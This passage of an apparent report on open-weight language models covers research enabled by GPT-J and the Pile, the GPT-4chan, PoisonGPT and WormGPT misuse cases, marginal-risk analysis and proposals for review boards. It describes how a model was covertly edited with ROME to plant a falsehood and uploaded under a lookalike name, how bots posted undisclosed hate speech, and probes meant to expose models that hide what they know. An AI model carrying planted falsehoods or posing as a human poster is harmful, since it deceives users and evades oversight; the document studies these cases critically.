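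The result is a correlation, and common numbers may also be easier for other reasons, such as being round. Black and colleagues expected the same pattern in GPT-3 and Meta's FairSeq models but could not check, because neither developer had released its data.

In her statement to the US Senate forum, Biderman listed similar questions that researchers can answer only with the training data, such as whether a model can work out scientific facts absent from that data.

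### Truthfulness and hidden knowledge

TruthfulQA, a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2021), contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles, that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models usually did worse. GPT-J was 17% less truthful than a GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, and the GPT-3 family showed a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues argue that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its false beliefs, so making models bigger would not make them truthful.

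TruthfulQA includes many questions chosen because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, which made the test harder for that model in particular. GPT-J showed the same trend of larger models scoring worse, which is useful evidence because nobody had selected the questions against it. The trend did not last once developers began training models on human feedback, because larger models of that kind scored much better. TruthfulQA needed only the models' answers, and its main subject, GPT-3, was available through OpenAI's API. EleutherAI's weights added a second family of models to the study.

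Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model might know the truth even when it says something false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then records the model's internal numbers for both versions and trains a small program to turn each into a probability of being true. The program never sees the right answers. It only tries to minimise

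(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) introduced a method for answering yes-or-no questions from a model's internal activations without labelled data. The method trains a probe to assign probabilities to a statement and its opposite, using a loss with two terms. The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes giving both 50%. Across six models, including GPT-J, and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

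The idea attracted alignment researchers because it might one day catch a model that had learned to tell people what they wanted to hear. But truth is not the only property that reverses between the two versions. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind proved that many arbitrary features satisfy the formula equally well. When they added one of two meaningless words to each question at random, the method often learned to tell the words apart and ignored the truth of the answer. In another test it picked up the opinion of a character mentioned in the text. The method finds a prominent feature of the model's internal numbers that takes opposite values in the two versions, and a researcher would need other evidence that this feature is the model's own belief.

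### How GPT-J adds two numbers

GPT-J was still useful in 2025, when much better open models were available. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how it, one of EleutherAI's later models and a Llama model add numbers below 100. They concluded that each model represents a number partly as a position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and partly as a position on a line. The models seemed to add by rotating around the circles. On the circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees:

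7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°

252° + 288° = 540°, which is the same position as 180°

180° / 36° = 5, the last digit of 15

The circle of 100 and the line help supply the rest of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal numbers with values calculated from this description and found that the model still mostly gave the right sum. This is stronger evidence for the description than a resemblance in a graph.

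In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion after studying models that also included GPT-J. They found many separate neurons that each follow a crude rule, such as responding when the answer lies in a certain range, and described the models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". The two accounts may be compatible, since many such rules could together produce something like a rotation. GPT-J got only about four in five of these sums right, so either account must also explain its errors.

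This research comes closest to what EleutherAI said it hoped for, which was to understand a model's computations step by step. After GPT-J's release, researchers took almost four years to produce a plausible but disputed account of how the model adds two-digit numbers.

### What the 100-billion-parameter models added

EleutherAI had argued that some research needs large models, but few of the studies so far used models with more than 20 billion parameters. The main exception is work by Hritik Bansal and colleagues at Amazon (2022) on OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads, each of which detects a particular kind of relation between tokens. They removed parts of the model and tested it on 14 language tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They could remove about 70% of the heads, and about 20% of the feed-forward parts, with little loss of accuracy. A small set of the remaining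 heads copied and continued patterns, and others had proposed that models learn from examples this way.

That suggests a large part of such a model goes unused on any given kind of task. The result might also be due to OPT having been trained on too little text. Bansal and colleagues did not have to apply to Meta for access to this version.

OPT-175B and BLOOM contributed more to research on how to run large models. Tim Dettmers and colleagues (2022) found a way to store the models' weights and do most of the multiplication in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed, without a measurable loss of accuracy. As with GLM-130B, the obstacle was extreme values in the intermediate results. The researchers kept the few columns containing them, about 0.1% of all values, in 16 bits and rounded everything else to 8. A model of this size could then fit on a single server with consumer graphics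 cards. They also found that the extreme values appear regularly once a model reaches about 6.7 billion parameters, which they could not have learned from GPT-2 because it is smaller.

Petals, a system by Alexander Borzunov and colleagues (2022), lets people share the hardware needed to run BLOOM by splitting the model's 70 layers among volunteers' computers. Intermediate results pass over the internet from one volunteer to the next, and the user gets about one token a second, enough for a slow chat. Unlike an API, Petals lets the user read and change the results between layers, and train small additions to the model that stay on the user's own computer. A volunteer who runs the first layers could reconstruct what the user typed, so Petals is unsuitable for private text. BLOOM's licence made such sharing much simpler than Meta's licence for OPT would have.

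Since then the US government has funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by David Bau, one of the ROME researchers. It hosts large open models on shared machines and lets researchers inspect and alter the models' activations remotely. Interpretability researchers usually get the access they need to a model's internals by downloading its weights, but a company could offer the same kind of remote service for a closed model.

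### The end of GPT-3 on the API and the Pythia models

Outside researchers also can't repeat experiments on API models once the company retires them. On January 4, 2024, after six months' notice, OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models and the later versions that followed instructions, and offered new base models in their place. Nobody outside the company can now rerun the GPT-3 tests in hundreds of papers, including TruthfulQA and EleutherAI's comparisons. In March 2023, OpenAI had given users of Codex, its model for writing programs, only three days' notice before ending general access, though it kept the model available to some researchers after they complained.

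GPT-J, released in 2021, can still be downloaded and gives the same results. This is probably the strongest scientific argument for open weights, and it does not depend on how dangerous or useful the model is.

EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B differed in more than size, so a difference in their behaviour could have several causes, which made them hard to compare. In 2023 the group published Pythia, a set of models designed for comparison. Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile and once on a copy with duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each model and the data order, so researchers can work out exactly what text a model had been trained on at any point in training.

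Belrose and colleagues used these checkpoints to test whether the questions a model learns later in training also take it more layers to answer. The two were correlated on every task tested, though the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. EleutherAI's own researchers used Pythia to test whether a model memorises a passage more readily when it appears early or late in training. The order made little difference, so a developer could not protect private text by placing it at a particular point.

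In October 2022, more than a year after GPT-J's release, Phang and colleagues described EleutherAI's interpretability research as still unpublished. Outsiders had done the best-known early work on its models. EleutherAI now says that its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times and that its research has led to over 200 papers. Download counts are poor evidence of scientific use because they include automatic downloads by software.

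### What researchers could have done without the releases

A release deserves credit only for research that would have been impossible, later or worse without it. The table sorts the main studies by what they depended on. "Training text" means the text the model actually learned from.

| Research | Needed the model's internals | Needed its training text | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Yes | No | GPT-2 XL, which it mostly used |
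| MEMIT | Yes | No | GPT-2 XL, or Meta's open models |
| Tuned lens | Yes | Helpful | GPT-2, though its failures would have stayed hidden |
| Memorisation | No | Yes | Google's T5, which also had public training text |
| Frequency of numbers | No | Yes | T5, which is less suited to the task |
| TruthfulQA | No | No | GPT-3 through the API |
| Contrast-consistent search | Yes | No | T5 and other open models, which it also used |
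| Addition | Yes | No | Llama |
| OPT-66B's attention heads | Yes | No | Smaller models |
| 8-bit storage, Petals | Yes | No | None of that size before 2022 |

EleutherAI probably saved researchers who needed only weights months of waiting, since Meta published FairSeq models of up to 13 billion parameters in December 2021, half a year after GPT-J, and the OPT models in 2022. This estimate assumes that Meta would have released its models anyway. If EleutherAI's example encouraged other developers to publish, its effect on research and on other uses of open models was larger than the table suggests.

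For the memorisation and arithmetic studies, the Pile would have been harder to replace than GPT-J's weights. The studies used only the model's outputs, which an API could have provided, but they also needed its training text, which was not available for GPT-3. Meta, Yandex and the Tsinghua group released weights without the complete training text, so their much larger models could not support the same research. In 2021 EleutherAI had argued mainly about whether to release the weights, but its dataset turned out to be at least as important to some of the studies it had hoped for.

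Much of this work also made language models more useful or cheaper. The 8-bit method soon became part of Hugging Face's standard software and cuts costs for companies as much as for universities. MEMIT could save a developer from retraining a model, and pruning idle attention heads would make one faster. Research on memorisation has a more direct safety benefit, because it gave developers measured evidence for removing duplicates before training. The two GPT-J studies most obviously relevant to deceptive AI, one on hidden knowledge and one on where facts are stored, mainly showed that promising methods did not work as hoped. Such negative results are valuable to anyone who might have relied on the methods, and most of them required a model whose internals outsiders could examine.

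## Misuse of the released models and the response

Researchers studied how GPT-J stores facts, but anyone was free to retrain the model. In 2022, a YouTuber retrained it to imitate a hate-filled message board and let it post there. In 2023, a security company passed off an altered copy as the original, and a hacker sold criminals a chatbot that he said was based on GPT-J.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher known for videos that explain new papers, fine-tuned GPT-J on the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common there. According to *Automated Trolling*, the training text came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, a public dataset that Antonis Papasavva and colleagues had compiled for research. The dataset held 134.5 million posts from a period of three and a half years.

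Kilcher then let the model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board. He started with one bot and added nine more. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reported that the ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods. On one day they posted about 15,000 times. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reported that, by Kilcher's count, this was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day.

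Other users noticed one poster, apparently from the Seychelles, in many threads. Some suspected a bot, and others a government agent or a team. The volume of posts and the occasional blank post gave the bots away. The model had learned from people who posted only a picture, but it could not attach pictures, so its posts were sometimes empty.

On June 3, 2022, Kilcher published a video about the experiment. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, opened a website where people could try the model, and released code for running it on a server. He did not release the program that did the posting, which he described to The Verge as the hard part of the engineering (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*, 2022).

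He also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, because it had scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Andrey Kurenkov rejected this claim in The Gradient (2022), an AI magazine he co-founded. On the multiple-choice version of the test, all these models did worse than random guessing, so any training that made GPT-J forget a few misconceptions would raise its score towards chance. On the version with written answers, an irrelevant reply counts as truthful.

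### From a warning to a block

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company had not finished a feature for restricting access to models, and its staff later said they should have asked him to wait. Instead, the model went up for anyone to download. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, chief executive Clément Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said the company had left the model up because its page and the video warned of its faults, and because Hugging Face had disabled the tool for trying it on the site. He thought researchers could use it to study such text and the weaknesses of existing tests.

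Others in the discussion objected that more than a thousand people had already downloaded the model. Hugging Face had rushed out its access gate by June 7. It disabled all downloads soon afterwards and later made the block indefinite. Its staff explained in the thread *Conditions for availability* that they had found no licence or gate that would ensure the model was used only for research. Kilcher had offered to accept any conditions the company wanted.

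By the time Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, The Gradient reports, and some had posted copies elsewhere. The block made the model harder to find and showed other users what the company would not host. It could not remove the existing copies, and GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were still public. Another Hugging Face user has since released two models fine-tuned on 4chan posts, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, though *GPT4chan Series Release* notes that he left out the "politically incorrect" board.

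### Kilcher's defence and the letter

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, led the criticism. She objected that Kilcher had experimented on people, many of them probably teenagers, without their knowledge, and that anyone could download the model. She did not object to training such a model, but wanted applicants to describe their research and sign an agreement before getting access, as some medical datasets require.

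Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber and that the project was a prank. He argued that people on the board expected bots and foul language, and that he had limited how long his bots ran. He also asked for one example of a concrete harm that his model made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. Os Keyes of the University of Washington told Vice that this missed the point, because the harm was foreseeable and nobody should have to wait for it. Kurenkov added that the release saved work for anyone who could program but had no experience training models. Kilcher conceded to The Verge that if he had to criticise himself, it would be for starting the project at all.

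No one measured whether the posts changed anybody's views. The OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes "significant harm" but gives no measurement of it. The best-documented harm was to Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and other hateful messages after she criticised Kilcher. Kilcher condemned the messages, which were written by people rather than by the model.

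On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a letter condemning the deployment. They accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for example to detect such speech, but called it irresponsible to post 30,000 messages without revealing that a bot had written them. By July 5 the letter had 360 signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau of Meta and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research. Papasavva, whose dataset Kilcher had used, also signed.

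Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but he thought condemning one independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. The letter carried no penalty, and Hugging Face had already disabled the downloads, so the letter could only influence what others did later. It showed that many supporters of open research, including Pineau, would still object to particular uses of an open model.

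### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security published a version of GPT-J altered to give one false answer, that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to walk on the moon. Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of Mithril edited the model with ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from EleutherAI's.

Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, report that the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test of hate speech detection. This is limited evidence that standard tests miss such edits, since a hate speech test would not be expected to include questions about the moon landing. They also claim that the model answers accurately on everything else, but ROME's inventors had found some damage to GPT-J's knowledge of similar subjects. Still, a buyer who relies on standard tests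 would probably miss one planted falsehood, because no test can cover every fact.

More than 40 people or programs downloaded the model before Hugging Face disabled it. In Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), Huynh said these were almost certainly people who knew about the experiment. Mithril was promoting its own product for proving where a model came from, and a Hugging Face spokesperson described Mithril's framing as an advertisement. PoisonGPT is therefore good evidence that such a deception is possible, but it does not show that anyone has carried one out for real. Users can easily defend against this version of it by comparing the downloaded file's digital fingerprint with that of EleutherAI's original, though this would not help if the original developer were deceiving people.

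### WormGPT

WormGPT appeared on a hacking forum in mid-2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with anything illegal. The security firm SlashNext tested it by asking for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result very persuasive. In a post quoted by Security Affairs, SlashNext said the service was based on GPT-J. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J since its launch, but would not discuss where its models came from. He claimed about 200 paying customers.

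Criminals' advertisements are poor evidence, and outsiders could check little of this. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) paid for WormGPT as part of *Malla*, a study of criminal services built on language models, but never received access. Other buyers made the same complaint on underground forums. The researchers still estimated that the service took in more than $28,000 in two months. At the monthly price they list, €109, that is roughly 230 payments, which fits the maker's claim about his customers, though some of them may have received nothing for their money.

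WormGPT probably existed and earned money, and it plausibly used GPT-J, but it is unknown whether it helped anyone commit a crime. Its maker said it was no different from other uncensored models or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules.

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services they had found for sale, and four of those nine ran on OpenAI's models. A free sample of one of the four stayed up on Poe, a public chatbot platform, from July 2023 to March 2024, in breach of the platform's rules.

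WormGPT closed in August 2023 after the journalist Brian Krebs exposed its maker, according to Information Security Buzz. Customers used it through the seller's servers, so he could add restrictions, as he had begun to do, and shut it down for everyone. Later sellers reused the name for chatbots built on newer models.

### Why so few cases are on record

We know about all three cases because the people responsible publicized them. Kilcher made a video, Mithril wrote a blog post, and WormGPT's maker advertised it. Someone who quietly uses GPT-J to write fake reviews or harassing messages has no reason to do the same. The text also carries no mark of the model that wrote it, so even the users who caught Kilcher's bots could not have identified the model.

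Reports of misuse can therefore be rare even when misuse is not. Suppose that people have used a model harmfully 100 times, and that each time there was a 1% chance that somebody would notice and trace it to the model. The chance that no report exists is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so silence would tell us very little. If the chance of tracing each use were 5%, the figure would fall to 0.6%, and silence would be informative. It is thus better evidence against large public campaigns, which attract investigators, than against small private abuses. EleutherAI's prediction that its release would do little harm has not met any clear counterexample, but for the same reason it has not passed a strict test.

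The operator of an API, by contrast, could notice one account sending 15,000 messages in a day and stop it. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who tested GPT-4chan, noted that GPT-3's safeguards would have prevented such a bot and that Kilcher had to use GPT-J. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its services, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningful audience. Nobody could write such a report about GPT-J, but OpenAI chooses what to publish, and the four criminal services that Lin and colleagues traced to its models show that it missed some misuse.

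Operators can also have an effect when they act late. Evil-GPT, one of those four services, relied on a model that OpenAI retired in January 2024. Licences do not provide the same control. GPT-J's licence allowed everything Kilcher did, and BLOOM's labelling rule works only if someone enforces it.

### Marginal risk

Kilcher's question about what his model made possible that older tools did not resembles a test that researchers later worked out in more detail. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 others published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They included Liang, Pineau and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, so both critics of GPT-4chan and developers of open models took part. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An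 analysis has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how much of that harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Collect evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse, including disinformation, phishing and biological weapons, and found that most skipped some of these steps. They concluded that research so far was insufficient to determine how large the marginal risk is.

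How much GPT-4chan helped abusers depends on the comparison. Kilcher's weights saved some weeks of work for an abuser who could already use GPT-J and a public dataset. GPT-J itself added a good deal compared with GPT-3, which was restricted by OpenAI's rules, because it let one person produce racist posts at a rate that would otherwise take many people. The effect also depended on where the bots posted. The board was already full of such posts and required no login, whereas most websites would have blocked the bots, as Kilcher pointed out. On a small forum for one of the groups the model insulted, a few hundred posts could have driven everyone away.

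WormGPT appears to have added little risk, because competing tools ran on OpenAI's models and a fraudulent email still has to get past filters and careful recipients. PoisonGPT added almost none, but the same method could do more damage in a widely used model whose answers people don't check.

### Objections and use in policy

One objection is that the baseline moves, because each release becomes one of the "existing tools" with which the next is compared. If every release raised the risk by 5%, each would look harmless, but after 15 releases the risk would have doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, or limiting the total risk, would avoid this, though someone would have to choose the date or the limit.

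Another objection to the marginal-risk test proposed by Kapoor and colleagues is that it requires evidence that is hard to collect when a model's weights are open. If regulators treat missing evidence as reassurance, they will be most lenient toward the form of release that is hardest to observe. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by requiring analysts to state their uncertainty, but they do not say who should bear the risk while that uncertainty remains. An analysis also describes the model as it was on the day of its release, while people who hold the weights can keep improving it for years. The argument for the test is that the alternative is often worse, because without a comparison to existing sources, anyone can condemn a model for producing text that a short search would find.

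In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration assessed open-weight models by the risks and benefits they add to those of closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies similar reasoning. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information a model provides if that information is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

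OpenAI made this comparison before it published its open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with open models from other developers. They found that the copy might add slightly to what those models could do in biology, and OpenAI released the original weights. Four months earlier, the company had written the moving baseline into its rules by reserving the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment, which gives some protection against abuse.

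## Proposals for community norms and review boards

EleutherAI, Meta, BigScience and Yandex set their own release terms in 2021 and 2022, and in 2025 OpenAI decided for itself whether the test results for its open-weight models were good enough to release them. Some researchers thought developers should not make such decisions alone. Between 2021 and 2023 they proposed common rules, ways to let people use a model without giving them a copy, and a board to advise on individual requests for access.

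### Advice on publishing research

Meta said it had followed the Partnership on AI's guidelines when it released OPT. Those guidelines, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), came out of two years of meetings with researchers. They contain six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should report a project's purpose, possible harms and use of computing power, and should make a habit of discussing harms with colleagues.
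- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project and praise staff who point them out.
- Conferences and journals should check how seriously authors have considered possible harms, and should have a separate group of experts from several fields examine papers that look risky.

Zhang and colleagues cite the Partnership's advice for individual researchers as a reason for publishing OPT's logbook and code and giving researchers the weights, but the advice covers only part of that. It recommended reporting computing power partly to show how many malicious groups could afford to train a similar model. It did not tell individual researchers whether to publish weights. The Partnership's closest advice was for conferences, which could reduce the risk of a paper by asking for a staged release or limiting the code to vetted people. Meta could have followed the recommendations for individual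 researchers and published only a paper.

The Partnership also suggested that the field consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that others could misuse. The US government set up that board after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership hoped that AI researchers would not wait for a similar disaster. It also noted two limits of this example. The board is American, while AI research is global. The board also once advised scientists to remove parts of their work on bird flu but changed its mind after they revised the paper, so nobody learned whether they would have followed the advice.

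### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argued that this discussion focused too much on which information to publish. A model's weights are information that people can copy, but they are also a tool that people can use without seeing how it works. A developer can therefore let people use the tool in limited ways without releasing the information. Shevlane called this structured access and gave GPT-3's API as an early example.

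He distinguished use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering the model or building their own version to get around the use controls. A developer who publishes the weights gives up modification and reproduction controls, and the use controls then fail too, because anyone can retrain the model to do what its developer had tried to prevent.

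Withholding part of the information does not solve this problem, because anyone with enough information to use the model can use it for anything. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to produce offensive replies. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but people could find substitute code online and use the full chatbot, including for the purposes that worried Microsoft.

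By this standard, Meta's request form for OPT-175B was a weak control. It influenced who received the weights, but Meta could not see what recipients did with them, and only the licence restricted changes to the model.

Structured access gives researchers less freedom than they had with GPT-J. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would suit planned measurements better than exploratory work, in which each result determines the next experiment. Approved researchers might also get deeper access through the interface if they agreed not to reveal how to rebuild the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric has since let researchers inspect and alter models remotely, although those models are open.

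One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the hands of developers. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model does not distribute power as people assume, because users can do what they like with the model but gain no say in how others use it. Powerful users may benefit most, since employers can use AI to monitor staff, but staff usually cannot use it to monitor their employers.

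This is a good reply to the claim that open weights are automatically democratic. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about developers, because in 2022 no outside body set the rules for GPT-3. The freedom Shevlane describes mattered a great deal to the researchers who checked one another's claims about GPT-J without asking anyone's permission.

He also proposed a central repository, a "GitHub for structured access", for developers who could not afford to run their own interface. They would deposit their models there, and a body of experts would decide who could do what with each one. EleutherAI and many university laboratories would have been natural users, but EleutherAI did not want such controls.

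### The Stanford proposal

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford University, appeared on May 17, 2022, two weeks after Meta announced OPT. It presented a plan for outside review of research access to foundation models, the group's term for large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The plan did not cover the release of commercial products.

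They gave two reasons why developers should not each set their own policy. One was that a single developer could cause serious harm by releasing an unsafe model, even if all the others were careful. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

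Real developers read the same research and may make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but the risk still grows with the number of developers who can decide alone. Liang and colleagues thought this mattered mainly for future models and accepted that the risks of existing ones might not justify strict limits.

Their other reason was that nobody knew how serious the risks were, and developers would learn faster by sharing what they found than by discovering the same harms separately. Commercial pressure to move quickly also leads companies to invest too little in responsible development, and cooperation could reduce this problem.

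The researchers wanted to replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with four questions.

| Question | Main options | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| What to release? | Access to the existing model (tests that the developer runs for a researcher, an API, or the weights), or the means to build another (a paper, code, training data, computing power) | Fit the access to the research |
| To whom? | Trusted colleagues, approved applicants, or everyone | Widen the circle gradually |
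| When? | After safety tests, after other developers release similar models, or after a set time | Release in stages, and move to the next only when certain conditions are met |
| How? | As a single event or as something the developer maintains | Let researchers report faults publicly, and tell users about changes and retirements |

The table makes it easier to see what was unusual about the release of OPT-175B. Meta gave the weights to approved applicants and published the code and logbook for everyone, but did not release the training dataset. A single scale from closed to open would combine these separate decisions into one rating.

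To make the decisions, Liang and colleagues proposed a foundation models review board, with members from universities, industry and civil society. They thought a board full of developers would not earn public trust, while one without any would achieve little. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research questions it considers most important.
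2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages that explains the aims, the type of access and computing power needed, and how the researcher will deal with ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal. They judge its scientific merit, its importance and its treatment of risk, and can put questions to the researcher. The chairs then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it.
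4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

Liang and colleagues expected norms to develop case by case from a review board's decisions. The board would decide whether a particular researcher should have a particular kind of access to a model for a particular purpose, which is easier than deciding whether the model should be open.

Developers probably had to keep the final say for companies to take part, since few would let outsiders give away their most valuable asset. The board would influence developers mainly through publicity, because the wider community would know if a developer departed from its advice. The strength of that pressure would depend on how much the public could see. The researchers recommended openness by default but left the board to decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and names.

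### A request to study memorisation

Suppose a doctoral student wants the weights of OPT-175B to measure how much of its training text the model can reproduce word for word. Liang and colleagues give memorisation as an example of a suitable research topic. She has not published anything yet, but she has run the experiment on OPT-66B, which anyone can download.

Under the Stanford plan, her results on the smaller model would strengthen her proposal. She would also have to explain what she would do with any personal information she recovered. A good reviewer would then notice that she needs Meta's training data more than the weights. She could generate the text through an interface, but she could not tell whether a passage is a copy without that data. The researchers who tested OPT-66B for memorisation had the same problem.

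The reviewers could suggest instead that Meta run the model on its own servers, compare her output with the training data and tell her which passages match. This would protect both the weights and the data, and she would not need a machine that can run a model this large. But it would take up Meta's staff time, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge as the weakness of having a developer run tests for outsiders. The board might still recommend it. If Meta refused, others would learn that it had gone against the advice.

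On the form Meta actually used, the student could request only the weights. She would have a university email address and a detailed plan but no publications, and so would meet two of Meta's three criteria for priority. According to Meta, staff screened each request for consistency and accuracy. That could catch a false identity, but Meta did not describe assessing whether a study was sound or important, or using outside reviewers.

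She might also have to wait. In an undated GitHub post, an applicant with a Nanjing University email address complained of waiting more than a week without an acknowledgement. One complaint is weak evidence of typical waiting times, but the form gave applicants no reviewer to contact.

If Meta approved her, she would have the weights but would still need the hardware. She could rebuild part of the training text from public collections, but not Meta's exact mixture. She would be free to change her plans, though, because Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* allows noncommercial research in general and does not tie her to the project on the form. It also forbids using the model's output in ways that infringe other people's rights or break privacy law. That could apply to publishing the passages she recovers, and she would have to work out the limits herself, whereas the board would have discussed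 them with her in advance.

The board's decision would therefore probably be better for this student, but it would take much more work. Meta received over 4,500 requests in twelve weeks. Three reviews of each would make at least 13,500 reviews, or 1,125 a week. If 50 board members shared these and spent half an hour on each, every member would work about 11 hours a week, presumably without pay. Requiring a proposal of two or three pages would reduce the workload, because fewer people would apply. But Partnership on AI had already warned that peer reviewers in AI were overstretched and that slow reviews could make researchers resent the process.

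### Open developers and API companies

EleutherAI's case against gated release was that dangerous actors could train their own models once the GPT-3 paper had shown that the method worked. Citing Connor Leahy, Liang and colleagues accepted that a sufficiently detailed paper could be as good as the model itself for a well-funded group. But they argued that in practice a paper is not enough to reproduce a model, and pointed to Meta's logbook as evidence of how much a paper leaves out. They also argued that even if it were acceptable to publish every existing model, the same might not be true of later ones.

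EleutherAI partly agreed, since it had warned that its reasoning applied only to that particular release. The two sides still disagreed about who should judge the next one. EleutherAI relied on its members' judgement, while the Stanford researchers wanted a process that outsiders could see and influence. In 2019 Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 partly to preserve a norm that no institution yet backed, which suggests that a respected board could have swayed some volunteers.

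BigScience wanted people without research posts to be able to study BLOOM too, so a board that approved individual researchers would have suited it badly.

Companies that sold access through APIs proposed a different set of norms two weeks after the Stanford post. Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined OpenAI and AI21 Labs in a joint statement, published in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). The three companies recommended that developers:

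- ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce the ban by filtering text, limiting how fast customers can use the model, approving applications and watching for unusual activity;
- test models thoroughly, reduce harmful behaviour and document the weaknesses that remain;
- employ people with diverse backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat workers well, including the people who review a model's output.

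These are rules for running a service. The companies hoped they would be useful "regardless of release strategy", but a developer that publishes weights cannot limit a model's speed or watch for unusual activity on someone else's computer. EleutherAI could follow the advice on testing and documentation, and partly did. The statement does not mention giving outside researchers access to a model, and the companies had no obvious commercial reason to offer it.

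Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported the principles. Percy Liang also supported them as a first step, but he called for more voices from universities, industry and civil society, and said that the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result. He wanted a wider group to help write the principles, which the companies behind them had drafted before inviting others to join.

Irene Solaiman's 2023 scale of release describes the choices without recommending one for every model. Developers face a tradeoff, because more open models are easier to audit and leave less power with rich companies but are harder to control. Gating does not avoid this tradeoff, because whoever controls access still decides what counts as a legitimate use.

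She also gave a reason to doubt that releases will go as planned. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first offered the model only through a hosted service and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Research on social effects, she noted, usually takes weeks, months or even years. The staged release that both she and the Stanford researchers discuss works only if the developer can keep the weights secret between stages.

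### The limits of a voluntary board

The Stanford board would have had no power over developers that stayed away. In the example of ten developers, suppose that seven join and that the board prevents all their mistakes. The chance that one of the other three releases the dangerous model is still

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

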